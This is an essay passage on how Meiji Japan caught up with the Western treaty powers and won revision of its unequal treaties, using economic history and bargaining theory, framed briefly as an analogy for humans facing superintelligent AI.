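# How weaker states closed the gap with the treaty powers, and whether humans could do the same against superintelligent AI

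## The treaties and the four conditions for revising them

In an unequal treaty, a stronger state uses or threatens force to obtain lasting privileges from a weaker one without granting the same in return. In the nineteenth century Britain, France, the United States and other mainly Western states, known together as the treaty powers, obtained such treaties from China, Japan, Siam (now Thailand) and several other countries. The weaker state typically lost jurisdiction over foreigners living on its soil and control of its own import duties. Japan recovered jurisdiction in 1899 and control of its import duties in 1911.

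Japan is the best-known case of a weaker party catching up with stronger ones and getting its terms changed. Its success may help show what humans could do if superintelligent AI came to have the kind of power over them that the treaty powers once had over Japan. Such AI would far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, and humans would need to close that gap or at least bargain for better terms. The historians and political scientists who explain the treaties were not writing about AI, so applying their explanations to it is an analogy. The analogy can be no better than the account of why Japan succeeded.

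### What Japan signed in 1858

Commodore Matthew Perry brought American warships to Japan in 1853. Five years later, while British and French forces were fighting China, the shogun's government signed commercial treaties with several Western states. Townsend Harris, the American consul-general, signed the Harris treaty on 29 July 1858. It is listed in "The World and Japan" Database as the *Treaty of Amity and Commerce*. Lord Elgin signed the British equivalent, the *Treaty of Peace, Friendship, and Commerce*, four weeks later.

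Both treaties set up extraterritoriality, the right of foreigners to be tried by their own country's courts while living abroad. Under Article VI of the Harris treaty, the American consul tried Americans accused of offences against Japanese, applying American law. Japanese authorities tried Japanese accused of offences against Americans. The British treaty went further on paper. British authorities also decided every dispute over rights between British subjects, and the consul tried Britons accused of crimes against other foreigners. The American treaty also sent claims for breaches of the trade rules to the consular courts, so a Japanese customs officer who wanted to fine an American smuggler had to sue before the American consul. Japan could post consuls to American ports, but no article let them hold court there.

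By the mid-1880s, Japan's treaty ports had forty-four Western courts, according to Kayaoglu's *Legal Imperialism*. The *Normanton* case shows why the Japanese hated them. In October 1886, the *Normanton*, a British freighter, sank off Oshima. The British officers and crew took the two lifeboats, and every Japanese passenger drowned. The British court at Hyogo acquitted the crew of misconduct, although similar cases involving European passengers had often ended in convictions for murder or manslaughter.

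Japan also lost tariff autonomy, a state's right to set its own import duties. The schedule attached to the British treaty set duties of 5 per cent on cotton and woollen manufactures, raw silk, coal and steam machinery, 35 per cent on liquor, and 20 per cent on anything not listed. The duty on Japanese exports was 5 per cent. Some of these rates were high, but Japan was hurt by losing the power to change them alone. The first revision went against Japan. The representatives of four governments, acting on identical instructions, obtained the *Tariff Convention between Japan, France, Great Britain, Netherlands and the United States* of 25 June 1866. According to its preamble, the convention was based on a written Japanese promise of November 1865 to bring duties to a general level of 5 per cent.

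Article XXIII of the British treaty, a most-favoured-nation clause, automatically gave Britain any privilege Japan granted to another country, with no matching promise to Japan. The tariff had also become a matter for several powers at once. In 1869 Japan and North Germany agreed to cut the duty on certain cotton and woollen mixtures by about 20 per cent, apparently without involving the four powers of the 1866 convention. According to a despatch published by the U.S. State Department, Japan seems to have assumed that the four would agree.

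Neither of the 1858 treaties had an expiry date, but both allowed for revision from July 1872 if either side gave a year's notice. Under the American text, commissioners appointed by both governments would decide on the amendments, so in practice the United States could refuse changes Japan requested.

### Parity, a decisive measure, and a signature

Japan achieved three things that are easily confused. A weaker state can match stronger ones overall, in output per head, industry and armed force. It can match them on only one decisive measure, such as the force each side can bring to a particular stretch of sea. Or it can get a treaty changed, which is a legal result that depends on other governments' agreement.

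A state can have one of these without the others. When Japan fought Russia in 1904, it had to match only what Russia could and would send, not the whole Russian Empire. The political scientist Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist explanations for war* that the Tsar and his advisers regarded an Asian war as a costly diversion to the wrong theatre.

The link between strength and legal terms was looser still. In 1905 a bomb meant for the Ottoman sultan killed twenty-six people. Charles Joris, a Belgian, confessed to making and placing it, and an Ottoman court sentenced him to death. Belgium, which was not a great power, objected that only a Belgian consular court could try him, and the Ottoman government eventually let him go. The treaty powers never imposed extraterritoriality on the Latin American republics, though many were weak and Western residents there asked for it. Kayaoglu takes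 these cases to show that power and self-interest alone cannot explain the pattern. Western jurists and diplomats classed states as "civilised" or not, and that classification mattered as well as a state's strength.

### Four conditions, and how a case fails them

Explanations of Japan's success commonly rely on four conditions. If we define these conditions loosely, they fit any country that did well. To be worth testing, each must be defined precisely enough that evidence could count against it.

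1. The lead is finite and imitable. The condition fails if the leader advances at least as fast as the follower can, or if the follower cannot acquire the advantage by study, purchase or hire.
2. The weaker side has state capacity: its government can tax, enforce law, teach, and raise and supply forces across its territory. It fails if the government can do these things only in part of the country.
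3. The strong are rivals. This fails if they keep to a common line on the matter in dispute, however fiercely they compete elsewhere.
4. There is battlefield proof, a victory that makes stronger states revise their estimate of the weaker one. It fails if no such victory occurs, or if the terms change before it does.

*Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) defines state capacity more narrowly in its basic model, as the military capacity to recruit, pay and equip soldiers, build fortifications and keep an army supplied. Its more useful point is that a government is usually more effective around its capital than at its edges, so a figure for the whole country can hide a failure. The treaties also directly made this condition harder to meet, because a fixed tariff capped a source of revenue that a reforming government would want.

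Japan's own record may undermine the rivalry condition. Kayaoglu finds little evidence that the great powers used extraterritoriality against one another. British diplomats consulted the other powers about how to answer Japanese requests, and the Western states presented a united front at the Tokyo conference of 1882. Rivalry could still have helped Japan in other ways, such as by making the powers compete to sell it warships or ally with it. A fair test has to separate rivalry's effect on the treaty terms from its role in supplying the means to get strong.

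The dates matter for the fourth condition because Britain signed its revised treaty, the *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation*, on 16 July 1894, before Japan had won either of its wars.

Japan's success alone does not show which of the four conditions were necessary. One of the conditions it met may not have contributed to its success, and the list may omit something that did, most obviously legal standing in Western eyes. Only cases that lacked at least one of the four conditions, or met all four and still failed, can help test these possibilities.

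### How long a gap takes to close

The first condition has some simple arithmetic behind it. A capability gap is the difference between two parties on a stated measure, such as output per head or naval strength. Suppose the leader stands at G times the follower's level and grows at a steady rate a, while the follower grows at rate b. After t years the leader has reached G·e^(at) and the follower e^(bt), counting the follower's starting level as 1. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the time to parity:

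t = ln(G) / (b − a)

If b is not greater than a, the follower never catches up.

Take a leader four times ahead and growing at 1 per cent a year, with a follower growing at 5 per cent. Then ln(4) is about 1.39, and dividing by 0.04 gives about 35 years. Over that time the leader grows by some 41 per cent and the follower more than fivefold. (The figures are invented and are not estimates for Japan.)

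The time a follower needs to catch up depends far more on the difference in growth rates than on the size of the lead. Doubling the lead from four times to eight adds only 17 years. Cutting the follower's growth from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, or raising the leader's from 1 per cent to 4, increases the time from 35 years to 139. A follower that needs only to get within a factor of two, perhaps because its opponent has commitments elsewhere, gets there in 17 years. These figures assume constant growth rates, but a follower that grows by copying will probably slow down as it runs out of things to copy.

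A lead is "finite" here if the leader's growth rate, a, stays low enough for long enough that a follower could outpace it. The ordinary sense of the word would exclude nothing, because any measurable lead is a finite number. A lead is "imitable" if study, purchase or hire can raise the follower's growth rate, b. This assumes that copying a technique usually takes less time than inventing it. A lead can have one property without the other. If copying lifts the follower's growth to 5 per cent but the leader grows at 6, the lead is imitable but the gap still widens. If the leader barely grows but keeps its methods secret, the follower may grow no faster than the leader.

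The Harris treaty took away Japan's jurisdiction over Americans in Japan and its control of its tariff, but it helped considerably with condition b. Article X let the Japanese government buy or build warships, steamers, cannon and any other arms in the United States, and hire scientists, military and naval men, artisans and sailors there. The main exception was that Japan could not obtain contraband or military personnel while it was at war with a country friendly to the United States.

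### Why a fight can change the terms

War is destructive, so it is odd that states fight over terms at all. Suppose a strong state would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose a tenth of the disputed value by fighting. The strong state can then expect 0.6 of that value from a war, and the weak state 0.2. Any settlement that gives the strong state between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore better for both than fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a settlement.

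One is private information. A government knows things about its own forces that others do not, and it has a motive to exaggerate their strength, because a state that looks strong gets better terms. Other governments know this and discount its claims. To be believed, a state has to do something a weaker state would hesitate to do, such as mobilising troops or going to war.

Fearon's example is Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even, provided that Japan attacked at once. If "almost certainly" meant 0.9, and each side again loses a tenth of the disputed value by fighting, Russia would hold out for at least 0.8 of that value and Japan for at least 0.4, which add up to more than the whole. Talking could not help, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims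 about its barely tested army, and Japan would have spoiled its plan by explaining how it meant to win. If the fighting then convinces both sides that the odds were even all along, they can agree on a settlement that gives Russia between 0.4 and 0.6, which Russia had refused to consider before the war.

Beating one state could improve the terms that a different state offers, because other governments also watch the war. Fearon argues that a rising state may seek out a war to show that it is stronger than others realise, and that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose because that can earn it a reputation for being hard to subdue. If so, a hard-fought defeat could sometimes have the same effect as a victory, and the fourth condition may be a little too strict.

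### Why the strong may strike first

Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem. A rising state can promise to stay moderate once it is strong, but no one can hold it to the promise. The stronger side may therefore prefer a war now to the bargain it would have to accept later, even if it judges its rival correctly and does not fear invasion.

How large a shift in power does this take? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works it out. Let d be the share of the disputed value that a war destroys, and let D be the rise in the weaker side's chance of winning from one period to the next. If both sides care enough about the future, the stronger side attacks when

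D(1 − d) > d

With d at 0.2, the stronger side does better to attack only if D exceeds 0.25. It does better to make concessions if the weaker side's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.2 to 0.4, but to attack if that chance is about to rise to 0.5. Speed matters because the weaker side can offer concessions in exchange for peace only while it is still weak. A slow rise gives it many periods in which to do so, while a sudden one gives it hardly any. Powell describes another motive for attacking, the burden of deterring a rival indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if this burden had no end, the United States might have to consider starting a war at the best available moment.

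The catch-up formula makes this awkward for the follower, because a large b − a shortens the wait for parity but also makes power shift faster, which invites an attack. Similarly, the evidence of strength that earns a concession also warns the other side of what is coming. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, whose government became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it learned more about his aims. A rising state might do better to hide its growth for a while and accept the old terms. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, thinks the Japanese army's secrecy towards Russia may have been deliberate. *Information, Commitment, and the Russo‐Japanese War of 1904–1905* counts the commitment problem among the primary causes of that war, so private information was probably not the only cause.

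The danger of a first strike also depends on what is at stake. If a war would destroy at least half of the disputed value, Powell's inequality cannot hold, because D would have to be greater than 1. Consular courts and a 5 per cent tariff were probably worth less to any Western government than a war in East Asia would have cost, so on this reasoning the treaty powers had little cause to attack Japan just to keep them. Control of territory or of a government is worth far more, so a much smaller shift in power is enough to create that danger.

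## How Japan acquired Western technology, 1853–1910

The treaty powers did little to stop Japan learning from them. They sold it machinery, their engineers took jobs there, and anyone could buy an English manual on running a cotton mill. But very few people in Japan could read English in 1853, and Japanese had no words for much of what the manuals described.

Some Japanese officials wanted to learn from the West even before Perry's American warships entered Edo Harbor. When Britain defeated China in the First Opium War (1839–1842), many in the shogun's government concluded that Japan would be next. The reformer Sakuma Shozan planned to modernise the country under the slogan "Eastern morality, Western technology", but little happened until Perry arrived. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) traces what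 the government did next and estimates its effect. The paper emphasises codification, which here means writing down technical knowledge in Japanese.

### Making Western books readable

Soon after Perry's arrival, the shogun's government set up the Institute of Barbarian Books to compile English–Japanese dictionaries for translating technical books. The translators had few earlier works to draw on, because for most of shogunal rule importing books in any foreign language except Dutch or Chinese was punishable by death, and few technical books arrived even in Dutch. Of the 463 foreign technical books from before 1870 that Juhász and colleagues found in Japanese libraries, only 23 are in Dutch.

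Japan's first cotton mill shows how slow learning was without a dictionary. Shimazu Nariakira, a feudal lord, showed his technical adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu a book in English. Ishikawa read Dutch but not English, so he sent the book to Nagasaki to be translated into Dutch. The translation took a year, and the book turned out to be about cotton spinning. The mill opened at Kagoshima in 1867, eleven years after Shimazu hired Ishikawa.

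The Institute published its first dictionary in 1862, in only 200 copies, and a much larger printing followed in 1866. Juhász and colleagues also credit the Institute's staff with a new dictionary in 1871, which had two to three times as many words and far more technical vocabulary.

Japanese translators built new words from Chinese characters, which literate Japanese already knew and which worked much as Greek and Latin roots do in English. In 1866, for example, the translator Fukuzawa Yukichi combined the characters for "electric" and "message" to make *denshin*, telegraph. Readers would have learned nothing from the English word spelled out in Japanese sounds. They also could not have followed a subject from one book to the next if each translator had used his own terms, and the dictionaries helped everyone settle on the same ones.

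Juhász and colleagues counted new words using a historical dictionary of 300,000 entries that gives the first known use of each. Before the 1860s, Japanese gained about 100 words a year. That rate hardly changed in the decade after Perry's visit, even though the Americans had demonstrated a working locomotive and a telegraph in 1854. Seeing the machines was evidently not enough to give people a vocabulary for them. The rate rose to about 500 a year after the printing of 1866 and to more than 1,000 after the 1871 dictionary. Some of the increase may be due to the sources, since more printed matter probably survives from the later years for lexicographers to search.

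Translators put only 8 Western technical books into Japanese between 1500 and 1860, but by 1900 they had translated 608. The total number of technical books in Japanese, including original works, doubled about every 44 years between 1600 and 1860, and every 8 years between 1870 and 1900.

The state employed most of the translators whose careers are known. Juhász and colleagues looked up everyone they could identify who translated a technical book between 1870 and 1885, and found that 74 per cent had government jobs. They argue that private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, because a rival could paraphrase a finished one and sell it. They consider 74 per cent a minimum, since biographical dictionaries leave out some of the jobs people held. But the figure could also be too high, because officials were probably more likely than private translators to appear in these dictionaries.

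Translations were also a minority of the technical books in Japanese. Japan's National Diet Library alone holds 2,823 such books published by the end of 1890, more than four times the number of translations that existed even ten years later. Unless a great many translations are missing from the catalogues, Japanese authors wrote most of what Japanese engineers and mill owners could read.

### Foreign teachers and Japanese engineers

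Some skills are hard to learn from a book. A master spinner could not write down every movement of his hands, and might not be aware of some of them. One of the shogun's purchasing agents wanted to bring back a foreign instructor, whom he called "a live machine", along with the actual machines.

The Japanese government eventually hired 2,400 foreigners, who worked for a total of 9,506 years, an average of about four years each. They spent more than half of that time at colleges and schools or at the ministries building transport, telegraphs, water supply and other public works. Native English speakers did 59 per cent of the work, French and Belgians 17 per cent, and Germans 13 per cent.

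The foreign employees cost about 2 per cent of all government spending in 1876, and in 1879 their cost equalled two-thirds of the public works budget. The government therefore had a strong reason to train Japanese replacements, and its hiring of foreigners had peaked by 1875. The Imperial College of Engineering, which it founded in 1871 under the young Scottish engineer Henry Dyer, taught in English from British manuals and gave students long placements in mines and companies. The government also paid for Japanese to study abroad. About a hundred officials and students left in 1871 on the Iwakura Mission, which spent two years studying Western society and technology. Foreign study was far cheaper than hiring foreigners, and never took more than 0.2 per cent of yearly government spending in the 1870s.

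By the 1890s cotton mills could hire college-trained engineers. Braguinsky (2015), cited by Juhász and colleagues, used data from 1893 and 1898 to compare mills with at least one such engineer to mills with none. The mills with engineers had many more spindles, used more Indian and American cotton, and were more productive and more profitable. Some of this difference may be because successful mills could more easily afford an engineer.

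Elementary school became compulsory in 1872, but many parents refused to send their children. In 1874 about 40 per cent of boys and 15 per cent of girls attended, and by 1879 the figures had risen to 58 and 23 per cent. The national curriculum gave at least 40 per cent of class time to scientific subjects. In 1909, in all but one of Japan's forty-seven prefectures, more than 90 per cent of new army conscripts could write a formal letter.

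Juhász and colleagues conclude that most young Japanese men could have read technical books by the 1880s. The men conscripted in 1909 are weak evidence for this, because they had mostly been at school in the 1890s. But how many could read them may not matter much, because a mill in the 1880s probably needed only a few people who could follow a manual.

### Paying for it

When the imperial government replaced the shogun in 1868, more than 250 domains still collected their own taxes and kept their own soldiers. In 1871 the government replaced the domains with prefectures under governors it appointed. Japan began to meet the state-capacity condition only after this change. Real government spending tripled between 1871 and 1874, although part of the increase was probably spending that the central government took over from the domains.

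The land tax of 1873 gave the government a steadier income. The old rice tax had taken a share of each year's harvest, while the new tax was 3 per cent of the land's assessed value. Farmers who grew more did not owe more, so the government could raise a great deal of money without discouraging production much. The official Kanda Takahira, who promoted the idea, had earlier translated a book on economics, so the translation effort helped raise the money that funded it.

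Because treaties capped import duties, the government had even more need of a tax of this kind. By 1884 Japan was raising about eight times as much tax per head as China. Japan spent 11 per cent of its budget on education in 1880. On these figures, China would have needed nearly nine-tenths of its revenue to spend as much per head.

### Which industries grew, and where

Japan changed so much in these years that we can't tell from its growth alone whether the books mattered. If written knowledge mattered, the industries with the most to learn from British technology should have grown fastest, but only in countries where people could read about that technology. Juhász and colleagues therefore look for this pattern.

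Library catalogue records in 33 languages show that 84 per cent of all technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese was no better supplied than other languages outside Europe, but the National Diet Library's count of technical books in Japanese rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890, more than any European language except English and French had in 1870. No other language outside the industrial West saw a comparable rise by 1910.

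The catalogues count titles, so they don't measure how many copies were printed or read. They also vary in quality. The Japanese figures come from a national library, while those for Arabic and Russian come from WorldCat, which pools the holdings of more than 15,000 libraries. But only very large errors could hide another case like Japan's.

The next step was to work out how much each industry had to learn. Juhász and colleagues gathered 460 English-language technical manuals, mostly from the middle of the nineteenth century, and sorted them by industry. They also digitised summaries of every British patent issued between 1780 and 1852. They then turned the patents, and each industry's manuals, into a long list of numbers recording how often each word or two-word phrase appeared, with less weight on phrases that appear everywhere. If P is the list for the patents and M is the list for one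 industry's manuals, the industry's "British Patent Relevance" is

relevance = (P · M) / (|P| |M|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the length of the lists. The score is 0 if the patents and manuals share no vocabulary and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored 0.146, the highest of any industry. Tea, spices and charcoal all scored 0.01 or less.

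Using English manuals avoids bias from the choices of Japanese translators, who may have favoured industries that already looked promising. If they did, a score based on their translations would have been higher for industries that were going to grow anyway.

Juhász and colleagues assembled export figures for 93 industries in 37 regions, at five-year intervals from 1880 to 1910. In Japan, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in industries whose patent-relevance score was one standard deviation higher. Productivity, which they estimated from trade flows, grew 1.2 points a year faster. The effect on exports is large, but patent relevance explains only about 11 per cent of the variation in export growth among the 71 Japanese industries in the test.

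In the other 36 regions taken together, by contrast, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with annual export growth that was 3 percentage points lower.

The results for Western countries are less supportive than they first appear. Juhász and colleagues find that patent relevance had a significantly more positive effect on exports in regions speaking English, French, German or Italian than in other regions outside Japan. The difference is 7.8 points, but the effect in the other regions was minus 7.0, so the Western group gained less than 1 point, compared with Japan's 12. Regions where people could read the technical books mostly avoided losing ground in the industries that British patents had transformed. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan gained much more because it started late and had more to learn.

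The timing fits better. Manufactures made up about 25 per cent of Japanese exports from 1868 to 1883, with no upward trend. The share started rising in 1884, and from 1896 it stayed at around 60 per cent. No other economy in the data went through a similar change.

The pattern across industries also reversed. From 1875 to 1880, Japanese exports grew more slowly in industries with high patent relevance, as they did in other poor countries. From 1875 to 1890, export growth had no clear relationship to patent relevance. Exports grew significantly faster in high-relevance industries only over periods running from 1875 to 1895 or later.

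This is why Juhász and colleagues find an effect only after 1890, but the effect probably began sooner. All of these measurements start in 1875, so the bad early years pull down the later averages. If the relationship was negative up to 1880 and roughly zero over the whole period to 1890, it must have been positive for much of the 1880s, when the number of technical books quadrupled and the export share began to climb.

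The result for Japan also holds under many changes to the method. It changes little if later British patents or American patents replace the original set. It also holds without textiles, without iron and metal products, and without exports to Asia, and some industries' greater use of steam power does not fully explain it.

### Rival explanations

Trade alone probably does not explain this, because Japan had been open to it for twenty-five years before its exports changed. Juhász and colleagues make a similar argument about the reforms of the Meiji government, which took power in 1868. The government had carried out many of the most important reforms by 1875, including the new taxes, schools, banks and army, yet the export share did not change for another eight years. Earlier studies they cite found no large benefit from railways or modern banks in Japan. Many other poor countries also built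 railways and opened banks but grew much less.

They also cite Sussman and Yafeh (2000), who studied how investors in Japanese government debt reacted to the reforms. Only the land tax and the gold standard seemed to make a difference. But this is little evidence about industry, because bondholders care about whether a government will repay them, and a reform could help cotton mills a great deal without changing the odds of repayment.

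The argument from timing works best against reforms that should have had an immediate effect, and is weaker against schools and colleges. A boy who started school at six in 1872 turned eighteen in 1884, the year the export share began to rise. A college founded in 1871 could be expected to produce its first engineers by about 1880. Juhász and colleagues reply that slow changes should produce slow growth in exports, while Japan's exports changed suddenly. This is a good answer on literacy, which spreads a little with each year's pupils, but it is less convincing on engineers, because a country goes from having none to having its first graduating class in a single year.

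In-person teaching is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Foreign engineers and their Japanese students would have been most useful in the same industries that score highly on patent relevance. The score measures how much British technology could offer an industry, and it is the same whichever way the technology reached Japan. Several large spinning mills trained their workers with translated catalogues from Platt Brothers, a British machine maker, but a mill might equally have learned from an engineer who had studied under Dyer. Either would produce the pattern Juhász and colleagues found.

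They see books and personal instruction as complements and do not claim that books were enough, so their 12 points cannot be credited to books alone. To separate the two effects, we would need a country that hired foreign engineers on Japan's scale but translated very little, or one that did the reverse.

China after 1949 supports the view that books are not enough. It had about 1,000 technical books in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s. Yet income per head was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950, and growth did not pick up until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's policies, especially the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution.

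Their other claim, that codification was necessary, is harder to test. Japan was the only poor country in their data to industrialise in this way, so they had little chance of finding one that did so without the books. *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, a survey of research on nineteenth-century government policy, describes the literature on its economic effects as thin but growing. Good evidence shows that Japan began to absorb British technology in the 1880s and that the state organised much of the effort, but it is much less clear how much books, teachers and schools each contributed.

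The technology Japan absorbed was also fairly old. Patents from 1780 to 1852 explain its export growth between 1880 and 1910 slightly better than later patents do. In this period, countries adopted new technologies about 45 years after their invention on average. Japan could learn to spin cotton by machine without keeping up with the newest British inventions, because the older methods still made goods that people would buy.

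### How far Japan caught up

Japan's income per head in 1870 was a little above Portugal's and Russia's. *How did Japan catch-up with the West?* (Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu, 2025) uses revised figures that make Japan 34 per cent richer in 1874 than the older standard estimates did. *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874*, by Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues, finds that Japan had been growing before 1868, while incomes in China and India were falling. But north-west Europe had been growing faster, so Japan was still falling further behind it.

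The early Meiji reforms did not change that straight away. Japan's income per head was 29.9 per cent of the United Kingdom's in 1874, 29.1 per cent in 1890 and 32.5 per cent in 1909. Broadberry and colleagues give no figures for 1894, when Britain signed its revised treaty, or for 1911, when Japan regained control of its tariff. Interpolating between the years they cover gives about 30 per cent for 1894 and about 34 per cent for 1911.

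Their figures for particular parts of the economy show faster progress. Each number is Japan's level as a percentage of the United Kingdom's.

| Measure | 1890 or 1891 | 1909 or 1911 |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 29.1 | 32.5 |
| Output per worker, whole economy | 18.5 | 23.8 |
| Output per worker, mining and manufacturing | 10.7 | 20.8 |
| Output per worker, transport, communications and utilities | 7.3 | 36.1 |
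| Output per worker, agriculture | 34.9 | 44.3 |
| Capital per worker | 11.0 | 17.4 |

Relative output per worker in mining and manufacturing nearly doubled in twenty years. This raised the average for the whole economy by less, because farming still employed 62 per cent of Japanese workers in 1890, compared with 16 per cent in the United Kingdom.

At the 1890–1909 rate of convergence, Japan's income per head would have taken nearly 200 more years to match Britain's. The same calculation for mining and manufacturing gives less than 50 years. Japan's industrial workers actually caught up with Britain's between 1960 and 1973, and its income per head caught up between 1970 and 1990.

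Japan was gaining on Britain partly because Britain was growing slowly. But Japanese income per head fell relative to American income, from 41 per cent of it in 1874 to 34 per cent in 1890 and 29 per cent in 1909. It also slipped slightly relative to Western Europe as a whole, from 44.5 to 43.5 per cent. By this measure, Japan did not catch up with the West while it was getting its treaties revised.

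The cotton mills look like an exception. Clark (1987), cited by Juhász and colleagues, found that Japan had no modern textile mills in 1870, apparently not counting the one at Kagoshima. By 1910 Japan's textile mills produced 96 per cent as much per unit of capital as Britain's, and its weaving mills 98 per cent. The figures for China were 79 and 66 per cent.

Clark's figures measure output per machine, which a mill can raise by putting more people to work on each one. But in 1911 a Japanese industrial worker produced about a fifth as much as a British one. Japanese industry could still compete because real wages were even lower, at about 13 per cent of the British level, so the labour needed to make a given quantity of goods cost about two-thirds as much as in Britain. Even so, Japan supplied only 2.5 per cent of the world's manufactured exports in 1913, compared with nearly 32 per cent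 for the United Kingdom.

Japan also needed capital, not just knowledge. Between 1891 and 1920, its output per worker grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than the United Kingdom's. Broadberry and colleagues attribute 1.3 points of this to faster growth in capital per worker and 0.7 to gains in efficiency. The two are hard to separate, since a new spinning machine adds to a mill's capital and also brings a new technique. But a mill owner who knew how the machine worked still had to pay for it.

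## Japan's treaties and Japan's wars, 1894–1911

Britain agreed to close its courts in Japan when Japan was still far poorer than Britain and had not yet won a major foreign war. Viscount Aoki Shuzo, the Japanese negotiator, and Lord Kimberley, the British foreign secretary, signed the new treaty in London on 16 July 1894. Japan and China began fighting over Korea on 25 July.

Britain ratified the treaty on 17 July, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between Great Britain and Japan*, and the two governments exchanged ratifications in Tokyo on 25 August. By then Japan had won a small land battle in Korea. It had also sunk the *Kowshing*, a British-owned steamer carrying Chinese troops, which probably hurt its reputation in London. Japan won its important victories, at Pyongyang and in the Yellow Sea, in mid-September, and few foreigners expected them. The *New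 York Times* ran the headline "China's Defeat Impossible" on 13 August, and Skřivan and Skřivan (2016) cite an observer who thought the Chinese naval base at Weihaiwei impregnable.

Britain signed and ratified the treaty before Japan had any victory that could prove its strength in battle, but some people got the order wrong even at the time. An American newspaper article, *The Anglo Japanese Treaty*, described the revision as following Japan's victories over China. Aoki and the Foreign Office had negotiated in secret, and Japan promulgated the treaty only on 27 August, so many readers probably heard about it along with news of the war.

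### What Britain and Japan agreed

The jurisdiction of British courts in Japan would end "absolutely and without notice" when the treaty took effect, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database.

The foreign settlements would become ordinary parts of Japanese towns. In return, British subjects could live, travel and trade anywhere in Japan, and lease land but not own it.

The treaty could not take effect until five years after signature, and Japan had to give a year's notice first. It would then run for twelve years.

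Britain gave up much less on the tariff. The schedule fixed duties of 5 per cent on goods such as rails and pig iron, 8 per cent on cotton yarn, 10 per cent on cotton cloth and 15 per cent on silks. These rates were mostly higher than the general 5 per cent of 1866, but Japan still could not change them without Britain's consent. The new duties were due to start within weeks, long before the courts closed. But Britain kept its old most-favoured-nation right until the courts closed, so British merchants could go on paying 5 per cent for as long as any other country's merchants did.

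### Why Britain agreed

Japan had been trying to revise the treaties since 1872. In 1888 it persuaded Mexico to sign an equal treaty, which let Mexicans live and trade in the interior under Japanese law. Britain and France then claimed the same access for their citizens while keeping their own courts in Japan. *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties* (Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues, 1999) describes how Japan's terms then hardened. Japan had once been willing to let foreign judges hear cases involving foreigners, but by 1890 it had withdrawn the offer. The Japanese public had been even less willing to compromise. In 1889 a bomber wounded the foreign minister, Okuma Shigenobu, after a newspaper published his proposals.

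British diplomats had long objected that Japan lacked proper legal codes. "Show us first your codes", Ernest Satow, one of the most experienced of them, advised in 1889. Japan had introduced Western-style criminal codes in 1882, but in 1892 its parliament, the Diet, postponed a new civil code. In March 1894 the Japanese admitted that their work on the codes was "in a backward state". Britain signed the new treaty before the reform was complete, and kept no right to inspect the codes or to withdraw if it disliked them. Hymans (2014), in *Why Recognize?*, sees this as a problem for Kayaoglu's view that Western states gave up their courts in a country once it had reformed its law.

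The five-year delay makes this less of a problem than it looks. Japan's civil code came fully into force in July 1898, when the treaty first allowed Japan to give the required year's notice, and the British courts in Japan closed in July 1899. Britain gave up its demand to see the codes before signing, but it did not place its subjects under Japanese jurisdiction until the codes were in force. The reforms also explain why Britain was negotiating with Japan and not with others. In an 1889 note, the Foreign Office was careful to point out that giving up its courts in Japan would not mean giving them up in China.

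No reform would have satisfied some foreigners. F. V. Dickins, a former Yokohama lawyer, told a London congress in 1892 that Japan could not really count as a modern state until it abandoned the Japanese language.

Britain probably changed its mind in 1894 because it feared that Japan would end the old treaty unilaterally. Japan's legal codes do not explain the change, since they were still unfinished. Crowds in Japan were demanding an end to the treaty, and a court case had made them angrier. In November 1892 the Japanese warship *Chishima* had collided with a British mail steamer, and the Japanese government had to sue the shipping company in a British court at Yokohama. The government won there but lost on appeal to a British court in Shanghai.

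*Relationship with Distance* (Suzuki, 2015) quotes a January 1894 memorandum by Francis Bertie, the Foreign Office official who later handled most of the talks. Bertie warned that domestic pressure might lead a Japanese government to denounce the treaty, leaving Britain with no trade advantages. He added that "we are not locally in a position to enforce our existing Treaty rights". Japan's navy was nearly as strong as China's, its coastal defences were almost finished, and it had 70,000 well-armed and well-drilled troops.

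So Japan's armed strength mattered, although it had not been proven in battle. Bertie did not think Japan could defeat Britain, and he rated its navy slightly below China's. For Japan's strength to matter, he needed only to believe that enforcing the treaty would be expensive.

Hymans doubts that this was enough to move Britain, the leading world power. The Foreign Office decided only to proceed "in a leisurely manner". When Aoki threatened to tear up the old treaty, Kimberley lectured him on Western nations' respect for treaties. The historian Oishi Kazuo, whom Hymans cites, finds that Britain made no significant concessions after April 1894, while Japan gave way on every disputed point. Hymans also argues that Britain would have won if the quarrel had escalated.

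He is probably right about that, but it doesn't contradict Bertie. Britain could have sent a fleet to keep its consular courts open, but the courts were not worth the effort. Maurice de Bunsen, the British chargé d'affaires in Tokyo, favoured negotiating because he thought that dropping the talks might drive the Japanese to do something rash, "curable only by gunboats".

Britain also needed a Japanese government that could carry out a new treaty. Many Japanese activists opposed any treaty that let foreigners into the interior, and some preferred to keep the old ones. In late 1893 a mob attacked the chaplain of the British legation. The prime minister, Ito Hirobumi, had the attackers arrested, and dissolved the lower house of the Diet when it submitted a bill criticising treaty revision. De Bunsen then advised London to negotiate while a strong and friendly government was in office. Ito had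 shown that he could protect foreigners and resist his own parliament, which is good evidence for the state-capacity condition, though this kind of capacity has little to do with taxes or armies.

### Merchants, shipbuilders and Russia

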